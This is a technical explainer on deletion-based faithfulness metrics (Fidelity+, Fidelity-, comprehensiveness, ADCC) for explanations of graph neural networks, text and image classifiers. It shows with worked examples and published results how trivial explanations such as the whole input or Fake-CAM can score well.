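# Why the full input scores perfectly on Fidelity+ measures, and how trivial explanations undermine faithfulness metrics

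## How deletion-based scores grade an explanation

Fidelity+ scores explanations of machine-learning predictions. Many of these explanations are selections from the input, such as atoms in a molecule, words in a review or regions of a photograph. To grade one, a researcher deletes the selected parts, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. A large change should mean that the model relied on those parts. Researchers use Fidelity+ mostly on models that take graphs as input, and use much the same calculation, under other names, on models that classify text.

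### A molecule and its explanation

MUTAG, a standard dataset in this field, consists of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Each molecule is a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each atom has a list of numbers, called features, that record properties such as its element. A graph neural network (GNN) processes the molecule in layers. In each layer, the network combines every atom's numbers with those of the atoms bonded to it and transforms the result using weights learned in training. After three layers, an atom's numbers reflect everything up to three bonds away. To classify the molecule, the network can then average the numbers over all the atoms and turn the average into a probability for each class.

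Suppose a trained GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic. A feature-selecting explanation of that prediction is a subset of the atoms, bonds or features, proposed as the part responsible. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, notes that chemists associate NO2 groups and carbon rings with mutagenic effects. An explanation that marks the nitrogen and two oxygens of an NO2 group would therefore look right to a chemist.

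The explanation could still be wrong about the model. The GNN might have relied on a regularity that no chemist would cite, such as the number of atoms, and the explanation would then be persuasive but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The same concern arises in lending, where American creditors who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring those reasons to match the real basis of the model's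 decision.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's work doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

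### Why researchers experiment on the model

An explanation can seldom be graded by comparing it with the true reasons for a prediction, because those reasons are rarely available. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) notes that most real-world graph datasets have no ground-truth explanations. Researchers have therefore built artificial datasets that do. In one of them, BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random network with one of two shapes attached, either a "house" of five nodes or a ring of five. The shape determines the label, so a good explanation should mark the shape.

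Even then, the ground truth describes how people made the dataset, and the GNN may have learned something else. It might, for example, detect only the triangle that forms the roof of the house. A faithful explanation would then mark only the triangle and lose points for omitting the walls. Amara, Ying and colleagues object to such ground truths for this reason in *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explanation methods. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues likewise argue in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour, even where that differs from the human labels.

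Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. A natural proxy is to experiment on the model by deleting part of its input. Marking the NO2 group as the explanation implies that it matters more than the rest of the molecule, and anyone with access to the model can test this by removing the group and checking how the output changes. Such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse.

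### The two scores

Let X be the complete input and S the set of elements that the explanation marks. Write X∖S for the input with S deleted, and h for the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. In their probability form, the scores for a single input are:

Fidelity+ = h(X) − h(X∖S)

Fidelity- = h(X) − h(S)

Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction degrades when the elements marked by the explanation are removed, so a higher value should mean a better explanation. Fidelity- measures how much it degrades when only those elements are kept, so a lower value should be better. Researchers average both over a test set.

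Say the GNN gives our molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. Without the NO2 group the probability drops to 0.20, and with the NO2 group alone it is 0.90. Fidelity+ is therefore 0.75 and Fidelity- is 0.05, so the explanation does well on both. Either score can be negative. Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX, a method that searches for important subgraphs, on a GNN that classified the sentiment of tweets, and measured an average Fidelity- of about −0.11. On average, the model was more confident with only the marked words than with the whole tweet.

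The accuracy form ignores probabilities and looks only at which class comes out on top. Let ŷ be the class that the model chooses, y a reference class, and 1[…] a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a single input:

Fidelity+ = 1[ŷ(X) = y] − 1[ŷ(X∖S) = y]

Fidelity- = 1[ŷ(X) = y] − 1[ŷ(S) = y]

The reference class can be the true label or the model's original prediction. With the original prediction, the first term is always 1, so the average Fidelity+ is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes after the deletion. With the true label, the average Fidelity+ is the accuracy the model loses after the deletion.

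The two forms can give different scores for the same deletion. If removing a different group lowered our molecule's predicted probability of "mutagenic" from 0.95 to 0.60, the probability form would give a Fidelity+ of 0.35, while the accuracy form would give 0 because "mutagenic" would still be the top class. Yuan and colleagues call the probability form more sensitive for this reason. Amara and colleagues prefer the accuracy form for classification.

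### Necessity, sufficiency and the names used for text

In logic, if A implies B, then A is sufficient for B and B is necessary for A. In the literature on explanations, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. The elements an explanation marks are sufficient to the extent that they preserve the prediction whatever happens to the rest of the input, and necessary to the extent that changing them changes the prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measures necessity with Fidelity+ and sufficiency with Fidelity-.

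The match is loose because each fidelity score is based on only one change, which for Fidelity+ is the complete removal of the marked elements. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a broader definition, in which the degree of necessity depends on many perturbations of these elements and reaches 1 only if all of them change the prediction.

An explanation can also have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose a molecule has two NO2 groups, and either one is enough for a GNN to predict "mutagenic" with the same confidence. An explanation that marks one group has a perfect Fidelity- of 0, because that group alone sustains the prediction. Its Fidelity+ is also 0, the same score a useless explanation would get, because the other group sustains the prediction after the marked one is deleted. The independence assumption fails here. Marking both groups would raise Fidelity+.

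Researchers in text classification arrived at the same two formulas. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call the marked words a rationale. Their comprehensiveness score is the drop in the predicted class's probability when they remove the rationale, which is Fidelity+. Their sufficiency score is the drop when they keep only the rationale, which is Fidelity-. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing because a lower score means a more sufficient rationale. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these scores can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, so reporting only one score means choosing what faithfulness requires.

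### Masks, baselines and the empty input

The formulas need a definite set S, which many explanation methods do not produce. A hard mask defines S by marking each element as in or out, while a soft mask gives every element a weight between 0 and 1. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) argues for hard masks because people find soft ones difficult to interpret. Yuan and colleagues also worry that multiplying an input by intermediate weights can introduce signals that the original did not contain.

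To score a soft mask, researchers usually convert it into a hard one, and the conversion determines the size of the explanation. Amara and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first keeps every element above a threshold, so the size depends on how many elements the method gives high weights. The second keeps a fixed share of the elements, so larger graphs get larger explanations. The third keeps a fixed number of elements, the top k. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked. They also computed scores at several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and averaged the results. On movie reviews, the average comprehensiveness of LIME, a popular method for scoring words, was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for words in random order.

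Researchers can delete words from a sentence, but a network that expects a number for every feature of every node still needs a number for each deleted feature. They therefore replace deleted features with a baseline value. Funke and colleagues report that this is usually 0, though the feature's average value is an alternative. Deleting everything leaves the empty input, which has no words if the input is text and otherwise has every feature set to its baseline.

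A classifier also produces a prediction for the empty input, and that prediction need not be neutral. Funke and colleagues give a toy example with four nodes, each with one feature, and a model that outputs class 1 whenever the features add up to at least 0. When all four features are set to 0, their sum is 0, so the model outputs class 1. An explanation that marks nothing therefore preserves the prediction perfectly for any input already in class 1. This result depends on the baseline, since replacing one of the zeros with −1 changes the class.

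### Where the scores came from

The graph version of the score goes back to 2019, when Pope, Kolouri and colleagues took several techniques for explaining image classifiers and adapted them to GNNs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each technique gave every node a saliency value from 0 to 1. Pope and colleagues defined fidelity as the difference in accuracy before and after blanking out every node with a saliency above 0.01. They also reported sparsity, the share of nodes left unmarked, and contrastivity, the extent to which the explanations for the two classes differ.

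Yuan and colleagues called the score Fidelity+ and paired it with Fidelity-. They tested both scores by comparing explanation methods with random explanations, fixing the share of marked elements at 30% or 40%. On a GNN that predicted whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, SubgraphX had a Fidelity+ of 0.45 and random explanations 0.12. GNNExplainer, one of the best-known methods, scored 0.11, slightly below random. Most methods beat the random baseline on most datasets, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the scores work. This is reasonable evidence that Fidelity+ can separate good explanations from bad ones of the same size, but it isn't evidence about explanations of different sizes.

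GraphFramEx then based a wider comparison on the pair, using ten public datasets and a graph of eBay transactions that included known frauds, and merged the two scores into a single "characterization score". PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, computes both scores in the accuracy form with the function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* and credits GraphFramEx for them, so a researcher can now obtain them with one line of code. In 2026, Nerini and colleagues still listed fidelity among the key metrics for graph explanations.

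In their 2019 results, Pope and colleagues scaled each molecule's saliency values to add up to 1 across all atoms and both classes. In a molecule of 30 atoms, a map that spread its saliency evenly would give each atom about 0.017 per class, which is above the cut-off, so it would mark every atom. Something close to this happened on BACE, a dataset of molecules that may inhibit a human enzyme. One technique, Grad-CAM Avg, had a sparsity of 0.0, meaning it marked every atom for at least one of the two classes. Oddly, its fidelity of 0.38 tied for the best in the comparison. Excitation backpropagation also had a fidelity of 0.38, but it left about half the atoms unmarked.

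The formula for Fidelity+ does not limit how much of the input an explanation may mark. An explanation that marks all of it will usually get the top score, although anyone could produce it without knowing anything about the model.

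## Why the whole input gets the top score, and when it does not

The Zorro method searches for small explanations of GNN predictions. In an appendix to their Zorro paper, Funke and colleagues warn that relying on fidelity scores alone can mislead researchers. Their first reason is that the complete input, used as a trivial explanation, "already achieves maximum scores" on Fidelity+ in both the probability and the accuracy form. They give no proof. The claim follows directly from the formula in most cases, but it has exceptions.

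### What remains after deleting everything

To score the whole-input explanation, let S be X. Deleting S then leaves the empty input, written ∅, and keeping only S leaves the input as it was:

Fidelity+ = h(X) − h(∅)

Fidelity- = h(X) − h(X) = 0

Fidelity+ is usually large for the whole input, because a model's high confidence in its prediction for a real molecule tends to drop when every feature is set to its baseline. Fidelity- is exactly 0, the score of an explanation that preserves the prediction perfectly. Large explanations do well on Fidelity- because they leave little out. Fidelity+ tests deletion instead, but it also tends to improve as the explanation grows, so it usually does not offset this advantage.

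Every explanation of the same input starts from the same h(X), so the highest Fidelity+ goes to the explanation whose deletion leaves the predicted class with the lowest probability. Deleting an explanation can leave any subset of the input. The whole input, which scores h(X) − h(∅), therefore gets the top score exactly when no subset gives the predicted class a lower probability than the empty input does. This is certain if adding an element never lowers that probability, whatever else is present. In that case, adding elements to an explanation never lowers its Fidelity+ either.

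Combining Fidelity+ and Fidelity- into one score does not solve the problem. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* includes the characterization score from GraphFramEx, which by default is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity-. For the whole input, Fidelity- is 0, so the characterization score is 2F/(1 + F), where F is Fidelity+. A Fidelity+ of 0.78 therefore gives 0.88, and a Fidelity+ of 1 gives 1.

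### A model with four features

For example, a logistic model might have four features with weights 3, 1, 0 and 0, and a bias of −2. It adds the bias to the weights of the features present, then turns the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With all four features present, z is 2 and the probability is 0.881.

| Features marked | Probability after deleting them | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- |
|---|---|---|---|
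| First | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.150 |
| First and second | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Third and fourth | 0.881 | 0 | 0.762 |
| All four | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0 |

The model ignores the third and fourth features, so the best explanation marks only the first two. That explanation and the one that marks everything both score 0.762 on Fidelity+ and 0 on Fidelity-. Adding irrelevant elements doesn't worsen either score, and researchers have proved a similar result for irrelevant edges in graphs.

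In this example the whole input ties for first place, but it would win outright if the last two features mattered even slightly. With a weight of 0.1 each, the whole input scores 0.781 and the first two features alone score 0.758. Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so an outright win is more realistic than a tie.

Size has a similar effect on real networks. Funke and colleagues tested explanation methods on three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, where nodes are documents and edges are citations. They trained four types of GNN (GCN, GAT, GIN and APPNP) to predict each document's category, and explained the predictions for 300 nodes per dataset. They converted GNNExplainer's soft masks into hard ones in three ways: keeping the top 30% of elements, keeping the top 50%, and rescaling the weights to run from 0 to 1 and keeping everything above 0.01.

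For the GCN on Cora, the accuracy-form Fidelity+ was 0.31 with the top 30% of elements, 0.45 with the top 50% and 0.78 with the 0.01 cut-off. It rose in the same order in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. GNNExplainer's ranking of the elements was the same each time, and only the cut-off changed. The 0.01 cut-off kept almost everything. Funke and colleagues measure the size of a mask by its entropy, which for a hard mask is the logarithm of the number of elements marked. On Cora, the feature masks had a size of 7.27, which is the natural logarithm of 1,433, the total number of features.

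### Redundant evidence

Large explanations also have an advantage when the input contains more evidence than the model needs. In the earlier example of a molecule with two NO2 groups, marking only one group scores 0 on Fidelity+. If the GNN predicts "mutagenic" only when at least one group is present, every explanation that marks both groups, including the whole input, scores 1 in the accuracy form.

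Suppose an input contains ten non-overlapping sets of elements, each enough on its own to sustain the prediction. A deletion changes the class only if it breaks all ten sets, so an explanation needs at least one element from each to score 1. A method that finds only one set, even all of it, will score 0. Deleting the whole input breaks all ten sets without requiring a method to find any of them.

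Such redundancy was common in the citation networks. Zorro builds an explanation by adding nodes and features one at a time until its RDT-Fidelity reaches a chosen threshold, here 85%. Funke and colleagues use this term for the share of trials in which the prediction stays the same when random values replace everything outside the explanation. A variant of Zorro then sets aside the nodes or the features already used and looks for another explanation among the rest. For every GNN design, about half of the 300 nodes had between 2 and 10 disjoint explanations. Two of these explanations can share a node if they use different features of it, or share a feature if they use it at different nodes. Funke and colleagues expect many more explanations if overlaps are allowed.

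Redundancy in the input can lower the Fidelity+ score of an explanation that is enough to preserve the prediction, as Zorro's results show. For the GCN on Cora, a typical Zorro explanation marked about seven features and four nodes, judging by the entropy of the masks. Keeping only the marked elements preserved the predicted class for essentially all 300 nodes, so the accuracy-form Fidelity- was 0.00. Deleting them changed the class for only 31% of the nodes, which is the Fidelity+ score. GNNExplainer's masks, which cover nearly the whole input, scored 78%.

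These figures also give a rough minimum for how often redundancy occurred. For 69% of the nodes, the GCN still predicted the same class after Zorro's explanation was deleted. Some of those cases are uninformative because the GCN also predicted that class for an empty input, but this happened for only 22% of the nodes. So for at least 47%, the explanation and the rest of the input were each enough to produce the class, and an empty input was not. This is close to the half that Zorro's repeated search found.

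Funke and colleagues draw a second objection from these results, but they seem to apply it to the wrong score. They write that Fidelity- assumes that nothing outside the explanation can sustain the prediction. By their own definitions, Fidelity+ is the score that depends on this assumption. Fidelity- tests only the marked elements, and several disjoint explanations can all pass it.

### When the empty input keeps the class

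In the accuracy form, the whole input scores 1 only if the model assigns a different class to the empty input, and 0 if the class stays the same. Every class 1 input scores 0 in the toy model described earlier, which adds up the features of four nodes.

The whole input's average score is therefore the share of test inputs whose class changes when everything is deleted. Funke and colleagues do not report this number, but it can be calculated from the validity of an empty explanation, which they do report. Validity is the share of inputs that keep their class when only the marked elements are kept, and an empty explanation marks nothing. Keeping nothing and deleting everything produce the same empty input, so the whole input's Fidelity+ is 1 minus the empty explanation's validity. For the GCN on Cora, that is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

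This calculation is correct only if both scores use the same baseline. Funke and colleagues describe the empty explanation as replacing all features with 0, but do not restate the baseline when they define Fidelity+. We can check the calculation against GNNExplainer's nearly complete masks, which should score almost the same as the whole input.

| Dataset | GNN | Validity of the empty explanation | Fidelity+ of the whole input (computed) | Fidelity+ of GNNExplainer's nearly complete masks | Highest Fidelity+ among the other explanations |
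|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cora | GAT | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Cora | GIN | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Cora | APPNP | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| CiteSeer | GIN | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| CiteSeer | APPNP | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| PubMed | GCN | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
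| PubMed | GAT | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PubMed | GIN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| PubMed | APPNP | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The two columns agree to two decimal places in nine of the twelve rows, and the three mismatches all involve GIN. The baselines almost certainly match.

The whole input scores between 0.50 and 0.92, so the "maximum" score is not necessarily 1. The score is lowest on PubMed, probably because PubMed has only three classes, compared with six in CiteSeer and seven in Cora. A network given only zeros is likely to assign nearly every node to the same default class. With fewer classes, more nodes will already be in that class, so their predictions will not change. The effect can be larger still with two classes. For example, if a GNN classifies an empty molecule as non-mutagenic, the whole input scores 1 for every molecule predicted to be mutagenic and 0 for the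 rest.

The whole input can get the top score even when that score is 0. If the model predicts the same class for the empty input, a smaller explanation can score higher only if deleting it leaves an input that the model assigns to another class. If no such explanation exists, every explanation scores 0 and the whole input ties for first. The whole input may also score well in the probability form. Suppose deleting everything lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises two rival classes to 0.3 each. The accuracy form gives 0 because the predicted class has not changed, but the probability form gives 0.5.

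The maximum score also depends on the reference class. If it is the true label, the average Fidelity+ cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the original inputs. The GIN on CiteSeer was right on only 48% of test nodes, so no explanation, including the whole input, could average more than 0.48 on that test set. PyTorch Geometric removes this limit by taking the absolute value of each difference. If the model is wrong about an input but right about the empty version, the whole input scores 1, where the signed formula would give −1.

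The empty explanation gets 0 on Fidelity+, because deleting nothing leaves the prediction unchanged, but it can score well on other measures. Funke and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the correct explanation of a node is the five-node house it belongs to. They measured accuracy as the share of nodes that an explanation correctly marks or leaves unmarked. Most nodes lie outside the house, so marking nothing was 84% accurate, compared with 81% for GNNExplainer and only 21% for PGExplainer, another mask-learning method. However, the empty explanation scored 0 on precision, the share of marked nodes that belong to the house.

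On the citation networks, the empty explanation also matched a real method, GradInput, which scores each input value by multiplying it by the gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to that value. With soft masks, the two had equal validity in 11 of the 12 combinations. Funke and colleagues conclude that marking nothing performs about as well as gradient-based explanations. But when they kept the top half of the same masks as a hard mask, validity for the GCN on Cora rose from 0.22 to 0.94. The soft weights were probably so small that multiplying the input by them left the network with almost nothing. If so, the low score reflects the masks' scale more than which elements GradInput ranked highest.

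### When the evidence points both ways

The whole input can score lower than a subset of it when some elements count against the predicted class. If the third weight in the four-feature model is changed from 0 to −1, the full input gives a z of 1 and a probability of 0.731. Deleting the first two features leaves only the opposing third feature and the irrelevant fourth, which gives a z of −3, a probability of 0.047 and a Fidelity+ of 0.684. Deleting everything also removes the opposing feature, so the probability falls only to 0.119 and Fidelity+ is 0.612.

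The same thing can happen in the accuracy form. Suppose the four features in the toy model that adds them up are 3, 1, 0 and −2. They sum to 2, so the output is class 1. Deleting everything leaves a sum of 0, which is still class 1, so the whole input scores 0. Deleting only the 3 and the 1 leaves a sum of −2, which changes the class, so those two features score 1.

In both models, the highest score goes to explanations that mark all the supporting elements and none of the opposing ones. This is more sensible than giving the whole input the top score, but explanations can still be too large. Marking the irrelevant fourth feature along with the first two still does not lower the score, and omitting a weak supporting feature still does.

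Parts of an input sometimes lower a GNN's confidence in its own prediction. Yuan and colleagues measured a negative average Fidelity- for SubgraphX on five of their six datasets, including the tweets, so on balance the unmarked part of the graph lowered the model's confidence. This alone does not mean that a smaller explanation would beat the whole input on Fidelity+. That would require some subset of the input to give the predicted class a lower probability than the empty input does.

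The citation-network results suggest that explanation methods seldom find such cases by accident. Funke and colleagues report 156 average scores for accuracy-form Fidelity+, one for each of 13 kinds of explanation in each of the 12 combinations. Only one is higher than the score computed for the whole input. For the GIN on PubMed, GradInput with the 0.01 cut-off scored 0.53 and the whole input scored 0.50, a difference of about nine nodes out of 300.

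Validity does not determine the whole input's score in the probability form, but GNNExplainer's nearly complete masks can serve as a proxy for it. They had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was again the GIN on PubMed, where they scored 0.35, below GradInput (0.41), Grad, a similar method that uses only the gradient (0.37), and Zorro, whose explanations are far smaller (0.36). This network may give unusually heavy weight to opposing evidence. Better subsets could exist in the other combinations too, since these methods did not search for the highest Fidelity+, and an average can hide individual nodes for which a small explanation scores higher.

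### When part of the input cannot be deleted

Some evaluations never produce an empty input. In node classification, a GNN predicts the class of one target node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Removing an explanation that marks only edges can disconnect the target from its neighbours, but it leaves the target's own features in place. PyTorch Geometric subtracts the node and edge masks from 1 to obtain what remains, and if an explanation has no node mask, it leaves all the node features untouched. Similarly, if an explanation marks every bond in a molecule, removing it leaves the atoms, so a prediction that depends mainly on nitrogen might hardly change.

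The largest possible explanation can then have a low score. In the original four-feature model, with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, suppose the first feature belongs to the target node and the other three belong to its neighbours. If the evaluation always keeps the first feature, the largest possible explanation consists of the other three. Deleting them lowers the probability only from 0.881 to 0.731, so Fidelity+ is 0.150, compared with 0.762 when the first feature is deleted too.

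No other explanation does better, however, because they all must leave the first feature in place. Marking the second feature alone also scores 0.150. The earlier derivation still applies, with the undeletable part of the input replacing the empty input. Marking everything that can be marked still gets the highest score available, unless some of the neighbours' features count against the prediction.

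## What these scores reward when they become the target

Researchers use fidelity scores to compare explanation methods, to tune their settings and sometimes to train them. When adding elements to an explanation never lowers Fidelity+, a method can raise its score by marking everything that supports the prediction even slightly, and it is not penalized for marking the rest too.

Tuning a single setting to maximize Fidelity+ can be enough to produce a trivial explanation. In Funke and colleagues' experiments on citation networks, choosing the cut-off for GNNExplainer's masks by Fidelity+ would have produced masks that cover nearly the whole input.

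### The size limit in GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph S, including its node features, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. H(Y) is constant for a trained model, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

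Part of a graph cannot carry more information about the prediction than the whole graph does, so the full graph always maximises true mutual information, although smaller subgraphs may tie with it. Ying and colleagues limit the number of nodes, |S| ≤ K_M, "to obtain a compact explanation", but they do not spell out that the full graph is always a maximiser without this limit.

The program itself minimises a simpler loss, −log h(S), where h(S) is again the probability of the predicted class when the model sees only the explanation. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, runs the GNN on the weighted graph and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Since h(X) is fixed for a given input, the loss ranks explanations in the same order as Fidelity-. The full graph does well on it but is not always the best, because a subgraph can make the model more confident, as SubgraphX's negative Fidelity-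 scores showed.

To keep explanations small, Ying and colleagues add the sum of the mask's values to the loss as a penalty. The four-feature model from earlier, here with weights of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a bias of −2, shows what the penalty does. The logarithm is natural.

| Features marked | Loss without a penalty | Penalty of 0.01 per feature | Penalty of 0.05 per feature | Penalty of 0.2 per feature |
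|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.363 | **0.513** |
| First and second | 0.127 | 0.147 | **0.227** | 0.527 |
| First three | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.266 | 0.716 |
| All four | **0.105** | **0.145** | 0.305 | 0.905 |

The whole input has the lowest loss without a penalty and, by a narrow margin, with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 0.05 selects the first two features, and 0.2 selects only the first. The model and its prediction are the same in every column, so the choice of penalty determines how long the explanation is.

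Later methods kept the objective and changed how they limit size. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, adopts the mutual-information objective and treats the selection of each edge as independent, because a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version of this objective called the graph information bottleneck. It rewards a subgraph for carrying information about the label, penalizes it for carrying information about the input graph, and caps its expected number of edges. The whole graph receives the largest possible penalty because it contains all the information about itself.

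*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (2023), a survey, notes that a fixed maximum size for explanations suits some graphs and not others, so some researchers instead cap the share of the graph that an explanation can include. A limit on mutual information adapts to each graph but is intractable to compute, so others replace it with an upper bound they can calculate.

All these limits are part of the training objective, and Fidelity+ has no similar limit. A researcher who used Fidelity+ to tune the penalty in the four-feature example would therefore lower the penalty until the explanation included all four features.

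### Fake-CAM

Researchers who explain image classifiers encountered the same problem. Many of them use class activation mapping (CAM), which produces a heatmap of the image. A layer of the classifier contains many activation maps, each showing where in the image the network detected some pattern. CAM methods add these maps together, giving more weight to those that matter more for the predicted class, and stretch the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and similar methods differ mainly in how they calculate the weights.

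*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless member of this family. Fake-CAM ignores the prediction and produces a heatmap that equals 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0. The paper scores it on two popular measures that compare the model's confidence on the full image (y) with its confidence after the image is multiplied by the heatmap (o). Average Drop is the mean of 100 × max(0, y − o)/y, which is Fidelity- as a percentage of the original confidence, with negative values set to 0. Average Increase, also called Increase in Confidence, is the percentage of images for which o is higher than y.

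The test covered six networks and all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. These are the results for two of the networks, with Score-CAM, usually the strongest of the real methods, for comparison. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Network | Heatmap | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
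| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-101 | Fake-CAM | 0.36 | 43.98 | 43.66 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-101 | Score-CAM | 7.20 | 47.93 | 14.63 | 78.55 |

Fake-CAM's Average Drop was between 0.15 and 0.38 on all six networks, far better than any real method's. Its Average Increase ranged from 42% to 48%, and Score-CAM beat it on two of the six networks, so Poppi and colleagues overstate the result when they call this score almost ideal too. The score is close to half probably because blanking one corner pixel slightly raises the model's confidence for some images and lowers it for others. Without the blank pixel, Average Increase would be 0, because the model would see the original image.

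Fake-CAM marks all but one pixel of the input, but it exploits scores that keep the marked region, so its results are weak evidence about Fidelity+, which removes that region. The Deletion score is closer to Fidelity+ because it also removes what the explanation marks as important, but it does so gradually, from the most important pixels to the least, and averages the model's confidence along the way. Fake-CAM had the worst Deletion score on every network because nearly all pixels tie in its heatmap, which leaves no useful order for removing them.

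In response, Poppi and colleagues proposed a score called ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

All three components of ADCC run from 0 to 1 here. To compute coherency, a method produces a heatmap of the image, then a second heatmap of the image multiplied by the first. Coherency is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity measures how much of the image the heatmap marks. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any component is low. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its 1 − Complexity component is almost 0. If Fake-CAM marks all but one pixel of a 224 × 224 image, 1 − Complexity is about 0.00002. This gives an ADCC of 0.006 on the 100-point scale, which matches the reported 0.01 after rounding.

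ADCC gives Fake-CAM a low score, but it would be a poor target for optimisation. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency because its heatmap never changes, and the same is true of any fixed pattern. A heatmap that always marks the same central patch, covering a quarter of the image, has a coherency of 1 and a complexity of 0.25. It would beat Grad-CAM's ADCC of 53.52 on VGG-16 as long as its Average Drop stayed below about 69%. Grad-CAM's own Average Drop on that network was 66%. Photographs often have their subject in the middle, so a patch chosen without using the model might well stay below the 69% threshold.

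Researchers have kept using these scores. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better evaluation methods, yet two of its three main measures are ADCC and Increase in Confidence.

### Searching for the best score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the text versions of Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why, if these scores measure the quality of explanations, researchers don't search directly for the explanation that scores best. They argue that it is a detour to invent a method based on some other idea of importance and then use these scores to show that it works.

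Under their version of comprehensiveness, an explanation can't select the whole input as its answer, because it has to rank all L words of a sentence. The score averages the drop in probability after removing the top 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all L words. Every ranking ends with an empty sentence, so all rankings get the same credit for the last step and differ only in how early the probability falls. In the original four-feature model, with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, ranking the features in that order scores 0.579. Putting the two irrelevant features first and the strongest last scores 0.182.

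A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 10^17 possible rankings. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, building each ranking one word at a time and keeping only the 100 most promising partial rankings. They optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for random rankings. It took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still scored 0.697.

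The obvious worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah consider three ways this could happen. The search might exploit quirks of the two target scores. It might find words that change the prediction only in one odd, half-deleted sentence, which would amount to an adversarial attack on the model. Or it might miss the words the model relies on.

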